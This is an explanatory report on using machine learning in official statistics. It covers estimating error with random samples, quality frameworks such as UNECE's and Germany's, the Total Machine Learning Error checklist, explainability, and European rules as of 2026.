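| Training / test cases | Mean squared error relative to ordinary weighted estimate | Relative spread of the error estimate |
|---|---|---|
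| 98 / 2 | 0.44 | 3.48 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The wrong model cut the mean squared error by more than half. Without a model, the office would have to sample about 210 people instead of 100 to get the same improvement. The difference between 0.44 and 0.41 is weak evidence about the best split, because each row comes from its own 250 random samples and the results for the same model trained on the full samples differ by a similar amount.

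The last column gives the standard deviation of the error estimate divided by its average. With two test cases, this ratio is 3.48, which makes the estimate useless. With 20 or 30, the estimate is about as stable as the usual variance estimate for a survey without a model, which had a ratio of 0.32.

The simulation was a fairly easy test. The missing input was unrelated to the one in the model, so leaving it out made the predictions less precise but hardly biased them. The model was also a straight line. The mathematics does not depend on the algorithm, but the simulation does not show how stable the error estimate would be with a more complicated one, such as a random forest or a neural network.

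Barragán and colleagues conclude that with this method the controversy between model-based and design-based approaches "disappears". That is true for a national total when the office has a random sample and everyone responds. The office can then use any model and still measure the error without assuming the model is right. However, De Broe and colleagues were mostly concerned with small samples and with data that do not come from a sample.

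### Where a random sample is not enough

All of these methods require correct values for a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Scraped websites and transaction records do not meet this condition on their own.

Non-response weakens the guarantee even in a well-designed survey. The office knows each person's chance of being selected but has to use a model to estimate their chance of responding. Dagdoug and Haziza explain that cross-fitting can help when people skip single questions, if the inputs explain who skips them. It is harder to use when people do not respond at all, because offices then adjust one set of weights for all the survey's variables, whereas these corrections are designed for one variable at a time.

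Separate models for each variable can also produce tables that do not add up. If one model estimates the number of employed people and another the number of unemployed, the two estimates may not sum to the estimated labour force. Sanguiao Sande and Zhang note that a linear model can avoid this because it amounts to a single set of weights that the office can apply to every table. A linear model also needs only the population totals of its inputs, while most machine learning methods need the inputs for every person or firm.

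Small areas are the hardest case. In the turnover example, a district with four sampled firms would have a standard error of €20,000 for average turnover, even though the predictions are good. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) uses regression trees to make estimates for such subgroups more precise, but the gain depends on how well the trees predict. If a district has no sampled firms, the office cannot measure prediction errors there, so it can either publish a model-based figure whose margin of error relies on assumptions or publish nothing.

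Computing time is another obstacle. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 test cases from 100, so the office can only use a random selection of splits, and it must refit the model for each one. Fitting a straight line takes a fraction of a second, but Istat's neural network for education levels took about an hour to train, so 1,000 splits would take one computer about six weeks. Several computers can share the work, and fewer splits would do for a rough answer, but a monthly deadline leaves little room for either. Cross-fitting with two halves needs only two models, so it is more practical for models that are slow to train.

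## Quality frameworks and rules for machine learning in statistical offices

An office that can calculate a margin of error still has to decide whether to use a model, what to document and what to tell users. The European Statistics Code of Practice has principles on sound methods and accurate output, but it was written with traditional methods in mind. In *Quality dimensions of machine learning in official statistics*, Saidani and Dumpert examined how well the Code and its more detailed companion, the Quality Assurance Framework, fit machine learning. They found the principles for statistical processes too abstract to be a useful guide. The principles for outputs are too indirect, because they concern published figures, while offices mostly use models in earlier steps such as coding.

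### Five dimensions for choosing an algorithm

UNECE's 2019–2020 machine learning project produced the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms to fill this gap. Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) present it as a complement to existing quality frameworks. Offices can use it to compare algorithms, old or new, on five dimensions. UNECE reprints the framework in its handbook, with the checks for each dimension.

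Accuracy in older frameworks usually means the distance between a published estimate and the truth. A model that fills in missing values can also get individual values or their distribution wrong, so the office should check these as well as the resulting total or average. It should test the model on cases kept out of training and estimate the uncertainty of the final figure. Statisticians have formulas for this uncertainty in linear regression, but for some machine learning algorithms they have none without extra assumptions, so the office may have to refit the model to many resampled versions of the data.

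Explainability means that a person can understand how a prediction depends on the inputs. In a simple regression the coefficients show this directly, so it needed little separate treatment in traditional rules. With a neural network, an office has to test how the predictions respond to changes in the inputs. It can shuffle one input's values across all the records and measure how much the error rises, or change a single word and see whether the predicted code changes. In UNECE's example, someone cut a finger while "chopping" something on a wooden board, and a model classifies the person as a cook. If the word had been "carving", the model would have predicted a sculptor.

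The framework includes two kinds of reproducibility. First, a colleague who did not build the model should get the same results from the same data and code. For a traditional estimator, a published formula was most of what the colleague needed, but a neural network's results also depend on random starting values, software versions and many settings. Second, the office should repeat the analysis with other suitable algorithms and assumptions, and find out why if the results differ. UNECE leaves out a third kind, repeating a study with newly collected data, because offices cannot feasibly do it.

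Timeliness normally means the time between the period a figure describes and its publication. This leaves out the time it takes to build the method, which matters little for a method that has been running for decades. But a model that codes a million answers overnight may have taken two years to put into production. The framework adds development and processing time, including the time spent preparing training data, setting up hardware and retraining.

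The Code already has a principle on using resources effectively, but machine learning can bring new fixed costs, whereas offices paid for the software and training behind their traditional methods long ago. UNECE defines cost effectiveness as accuracy per unit of cost. This measure is a poor guide on its own because it can favour a model that is too inaccurate to use. A model that is right 80% of the time and costs €40,000 scores 2 percentage points per €1,000, while one that is right 60% of the time and costs €20,000 scores 3, although its codes may be useless. UNECE adds a second test, whether the savings repay the investment, but an office also needs to set a minimum accuracy before it compares costs.

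### A regression or a neural network?

Suppose an office codes 200,000 job descriptions a year and has to choose between a logistic regression and a neural network.

The network will probably code individual answers more accurately, as it did at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The office should also compare each model's occupation totals with those from a random sample coded by experts, because the model that makes fewer mistakes can still produce more biased totals.

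The regression is easier to explain than the network. If the word "nurse" has a weight of 3 for registered nurses and 1 for nursing assistants, it multiplies the odds of the code for registered nurses relative to the code for nursing assistants by e², or about 7. Nobody can read a network's internal numbers this way. But the regression has a weight for every combination of word and code, so the office can explain a single prediction much more easily than the whole model.

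For reproducibility, the office can save the random starting values and have a second person retrain each model. It can also compare the two models' estimates. If the network estimates 10,400 nurses and the regression 10,150, and the difference has a standard error of 200, chance could explain the gap. Both estimates could still be wrong, since the models were trained on the same codes assigned by clerks.

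Both models can code a year's answers quickly, but the network takes longer to develop, especially if the office first has to buy hardware and get security clearance for it.

The costs depend on how much clerical work each model saves. Suppose that, at the same accuracy, the regression codes 60% of answers automatically and the network 70%. If a clerk costs €2 per answer, the network saves €40,000 a year more than the regression. If the network also costs €15,000 a year more to run and €60,000 to set up, the office recovers the set-up cost in 2.4 years. If two other projects share the hardware and training, the office's share of the set-up cost is €20,000, which it recovers in about ten months. An office with 20,000 answers a year would save €4,000, less than the extra running cost, and should keep the regression.

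The framework does not specify how to weigh the five dimensions against one another, but UNECE says that the weighting can depend on the business need. Staff who choose from a model's three best suggestions may care most about accuracy, while users of an economic forecast might prefer a slightly less accurate model they can understand.

### Stable results under changed conditions

Saidani and Dumpert, who work at Germany's statistical office, argue that the five dimensions omit the important question of how a model behaves when conditions differ from those in training. They therefore add robustness, meaning that small disturbances should not change the results much. The disturbances can be outliers, a different mix of cases, gradual drift or another choice of settings.

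In official statistics, the published totals most need to be stable. Saidani and Dumpert acknowledge that they are the hardest results to test, because many processing steps in separate software come between the model and the table. They suggest testing how much the accuracy measures change in simulated bad conditions. For example, a statistical office could add "order now" to the websites of some test firms that do not sell online, measure how far specificity falls, and calculate the effect on the count of firms that do. The test covers only the changes that someone thought to simulate, so the office still needs new labelled cases.

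The German dimensions are the first of four planned steps. The next three are guidelines for developing models, measures of quality, and a standard for documenting quality. Saidani and Dumpert treat fairness as an issue that affects several dimensions, while Schenk and Kern want it to be a separate dimension.

### Total Machine Learning Error

The quality dimensions help an office compare models, but they do not identify where errors come from. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) proposes a list of error sources, modelled on one that survey statisticians already use.

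Total survey error consists of measurement errors and representation errors. Measurement errors occur when a question does not capture the intended concept, people answer it wrongly, or staff make mistakes in processing the answers. Representation errors occur when the list of people is incomplete, the sample differs from the population by chance, or some people do not respond.

The Total Machine Learning Error framework applies the same division to the training of a model. For a model that recognises online sellers, the errors could be these:

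| Side | Source of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Inputs | The software copies only part of a website |
| Measurement | Labels | A labeller overlooks a shop |
| Measurement | Model assumptions | The model ignores word order, although it matters |
| Measurement | Fitted parameters | Several sets of weights fit equally well, and the office gets an unstable one |
| Representation | Training population | The training firms date from 2022, but the figure is for 2026 |
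| Representation | Training frame | The list of firms leaves out new ones |
| Representation | Training sample | The firms chosen from the list are unusual |

Errors in measurement, coverage and sampling have close parallels in surveys. The training population is harder to understand. Puts and colleagues explain it with the example of a machine that makes bolts and packs them in boxes of 100. We can ask how many bolts in a particular box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. Official statistics usually answer the first kind of question, such as how many firms sold online in 2026. A model learns about the machine from earlier boxes. If the machine has changed since then, the model can be wrong about the new box even if the office checked every bolt in the old ones.

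The new data to which an office applies the model also contain ordinary survey errors. Schenk and Kern add that, if the aim is prediction, the errors in the training data should resemble those in the data the model will process. Correcting the spelling in training answers but not in new ones may therefore make the model worse.

The framework also shows the limits of an ordinary test set. The cases in such a set come from the same source as the training data, so they test whether the model has learned the relationships in those data (internal validity), but not whether it works elsewhere (external validity). A version of the Dutch classifier of innovative firms, based on a large language model, was 86% to 87% accurate on copies of the websites from different dates, but only 72% accurate on new websites.

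The Dutch search for online platforms shows why high accuracy is not enough even on realistic data. A model trained on about equal numbers of platforms and other organisations was 82% accurate on its test set. Puts and colleagues then compared four ways of estimating the number of platforms in a set of websites that really contained 69:

| Method | Estimated platforms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the model's predictions | 2,991 | 90.1% |
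| Adding up its probabilities | 7,657 | 90.1% |
| Adding up probabilities adjusted for the rarity of platforms | 637 | 98.5% |
| The same with several models combined | 306 | 99.3% |

The best method was more than 99% accurate, yet its estimate was over four times too high. Only 0.22% of Dutch businesses with a website are platforms, so a model that never predicted a platform would be about 99.8% accurate.

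In a third study, local experts in Eindhoven named 110 websites of creative businesses. Researchers trained a model on these and a random sample of other sites, and it was 86% accurate on its test set. But when they checked 370 of the sites it scored relatively high, only 52% belonged to creative businesses. They added the 370 sites to the training data and fitted a new model. Its test accuracy was 85%, but 87% of the sites in its highest-scoring group belonged to creative businesses. Test accuracy did not reflect this improvement, which is hard to measure exactly because the two checks covered somewhat different groups of websites.

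Puts and colleagues recommend testing a model on a different part of the population from the one it was trained on, which is a demanding test of how well it generalises. But to correct a published total, the office still needs a random sample of the population that the total describes.

The framework has no formula for adding up the errors. Saidani and others argued in an earlier German paper that the survey errors are hard to translate into machine learning. Puts and colleagues largely agree, and consider errors from model assumptions almost impossible to quantify. The framework is therefore most useful as a checklist. An office that has correct values for a random sample can measure the total error without separating the sources, but it needs something like this list to work out what to fix.

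### Does a well-tested model need an explanation?

The difference estimator gives an unbiased total even if nobody understands the model, provided the office has correct values for a random sample. If only accuracy matters and the office draws a new sample for every figure, explaining the model does not make the total more valid.

UNECE nevertheless advises offices that use complex algorithms to make a strong effort to explain them. One reason is that a model can make accurate predictions using the wrong information. UNECE describes a system meant to predict the risk of pneumonia from X-ray images that had instead learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine. Doctors used portable machines for patients in critical condition, so the type of machine helped predict the risk. The system could have scored well on a random sample from the same hospitals, but it would fail if they started using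 portable machines for everyone.

This matters for offices because few can afford a large new sample every month, and between samples they rely on the model continuing to work. Early versions of the Dutch classifier of innovative firms did well in tests but relied on fragments of email addresses, which the developers discovered only when they looked at the most informative words. A test set would have revealed the problem only after websites had changed. Explanations also help when a firm disputes its industry code, or when a table covers a group too small to have enough test cases.

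Explanations of a model's predictions can also mislead. A common chart shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. UNECE warns that this method assumes the inputs are unrelated. If an office varies age but keeps employment status fixed, the chart will include predictions for 20-year-old pensioners. Even a plausible explanation of the predictions is not evidence that a total based on them is correct.

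The law can require some explanation even when a model's accuracy is known. In *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks*, Dumpert (2025) writes that German authorities must document the essential steps of their work so that courts, parliaments and supervisors can review it. This requires a traceable process, though not necessarily an account of every weight in a network.

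The random sample should come first, because without it the office does not know how wrong the figure is. How much explanation the office needs depends on how long it will use the model without a new sample and on whether individual codes have consequences.

### Does AI need its own ethical framework?

UNECE's group on data science and modern methods has written a separate framework on responsible AI. According to The Living Library, a website that collects work on governance, the framework's main principles include fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, with guidelines and examples for each. In 2021, Statistics Canada published a text on responsible machine learning, and the UK Statistics Authority published one on the ethics of machine learning.

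Dumpert argues that German official statistics need no such framework. Working from the goals in these three texts, the German office identified six risks and asked whether existing rules already deal with them:

| Risk | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|
| Incorrect statistics | Quality rules on sound methods and accuracy |
| Profiles of individual people | A constitutional court ruling of 1983 and the statistics law |
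| Nobody is responsible for a decision | Legal responsibility of the office, and rules on documentation |
| Leaks of confidential data | German and European statistics law |
| Stronger bias against some groups | Quality rules on accuracy for subgroups |
| Environmental damage | No comprehensive rule |

Only energy and water use lacked a clear rule. Dumpert adds that an authority's ethical framework could not override laws passed by parliament. In Germany, almost all official statistics require a specific law, so parliament has already weighed many of the ethical questions.

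The argument is a convincing warning against writing the same duties twice, but some of it is overstated. Dumpert writes that the risk of profiling "cannot arise" because the law excludes it, but a legal ban does not prevent a mistake or a breach. The existing rules also include Germany's new quality dimensions for machine learning, which the office developed because the older ones were not specific enough. The disagreement with UNECE is therefore smaller than it first appears, since both sides accept that offices need guidance written for machine learning.

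The conclusion also depends on German law. A country with a weaker statistics act, or no comparable court ruling, might find more gaps. Dumpert considers only machine learning in the production of statistics and leaves out generative AI for summaries, translations and other documents. An office that answers users' questions with a chatbot would have to assess the chatbot's risks separately.

### Which rules bind offices in 2026

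The main texts differ a good deal in their force:

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| EU statistics regulation and national statistics laws | Binding law |
| European Code of Practice and Quality Assurance Framework | Commitments by the statistical authorities |
| German quality dimensions and guidelines for machine learning | Binding within German official statistics |
| UNECE frameworks on algorithms and responsible AI | Advice |
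| Total Machine Learning Error | Research proposal |
| AIML4OS standards | In preparation in spring 2026 |

The EU amended the regulation for the second time in November 2024, according to Statistics Poland. In the 2025 European survey, ten of the 26 national offices that used machine learning had their own rules for it.

Neither the UNECE quality framework nor the German dimensions set a minimum accuracy. Saidani and Dumpert write that the accuracy needed depends on the use, and that subject experts should choose the measure. The UNECE framework also has no fixed rule for when a second algorithm corroborates the first. A universal threshold for classification accuracy would be a bad idea, because the Dutch platform model would have passed even a 99% threshold. An office could more sensibly set an error limit for each published figure, such as a root mean squared error below 2 percentage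 points for a regional share.

Without such limits, an office can comply with the rules and still publish a poor figure. The German guidelines that Dumpert quotes concern procedure. One requires a project to document its methods and its reasons for choosing them. Another requires it to define what should remain stable in a robustness test, such as single predictions or totals. A project could meet both requirements and still find that its model is unstable.

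European offices are working on common standards. AIML4OS, the European project on AI in official statistics, held a workshop on them in Heerlen, the Netherlands, in March 2026. The project aims to create one framework for statistical models, machine learning and generative AI. It planned to settle the quality dimensions and the principles for methods and implementation by early May, have most of the framework in place by the end of 2026, and refine it and add examples in the first half of 2027. *AIML4OS WP5 Standards, methodological and implementation frameworks* (Grippo, 2024) cautions that standards are useful only up to a point, because no single solution fits every use.

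The project is coordinating this work with changes to the Code of Practice and the Quality Assurance Framework. At the Code's anniversary event in November 2025, a panel discussed how the Code could take account of AI, and Eurostat's director-general, Mariana Kotzeva, called for urgent reflection before the Code's "upcoming revision".

The heads of Europe's statistical offices met in Luxembourg on 5 February 2026 to discuss AI. According to Statistics Poland's *AI in official statistics*, they considered how ready the offices were and where they needed joint European action. Their questions included what offices need to be ready for AI, what should come first, and how to work with governments, data holders and AI search engines, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *61st meeting of the European Statistical System Committee held*. These questions are mostly about strategy, and rules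 on accuracy would have to come from the more technical work on standards.

There is little evidence so far that the frameworks change what offices publish. Germany has gone furthest by making its dimensions and guidelines binding, but Dumpert gives no example of a model that an office rejected or improved because of them. In a research exercise, Schenk and Kern used the five UNECE dimensions to examine models of unemployment. Puts and colleagues say that having their framework in mind helped in the Eindhoven study, which is encouraging, but they were judging their own method.

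Some offices follow practices that the frameworks recommend. Statistics Austria records the data behind each version of its model, and Insee checks a sample of new codes every month. These practices may have developed from the offices' own experience, since staff who run a model for several years are likely to see that it needs monitoring.

### What users are told about models

European quality rules require offices to make their methods public and inform users about them. UNECE advises publishing the results of reproducibility checks, where possible, in the quality statement that accompanies a release. The rules and the advice apply to the method as a whole, so an office can follow them by describing its model in a methods document that few readers of its published tables will open.

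In practice, statistical offices vary in what they tell users about their use of machine learning. Statistics Canada describes its coding model in the guide to its census. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics is unusually open in publishing the share of injury codes that its software assigns each year, but it does not publish how accurate those codes are. Statistics Poland publishes an F-score for each crop it maps by satellite, but no margin of error. Germany has labelled its early turnover estimates as experimental, which at least warns users to be careful.

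The last of Saidani and Dumpert's four steps is a standard form of quality documentation. For an occupation table, the office could write a short but useful note stating that a model assigned 65% of the codes, that experts checked a random sample of 1,000 answers in March, and that the model's errors make the number of nurses about 3% too high. If the office has corrected the number, it should state this and give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty of the correction. It should also name the groups for which the sample was too small to check. Most readers do not need to know whether the model was a random forest or a neural network, but other statisticians will want to find this in the methods document.
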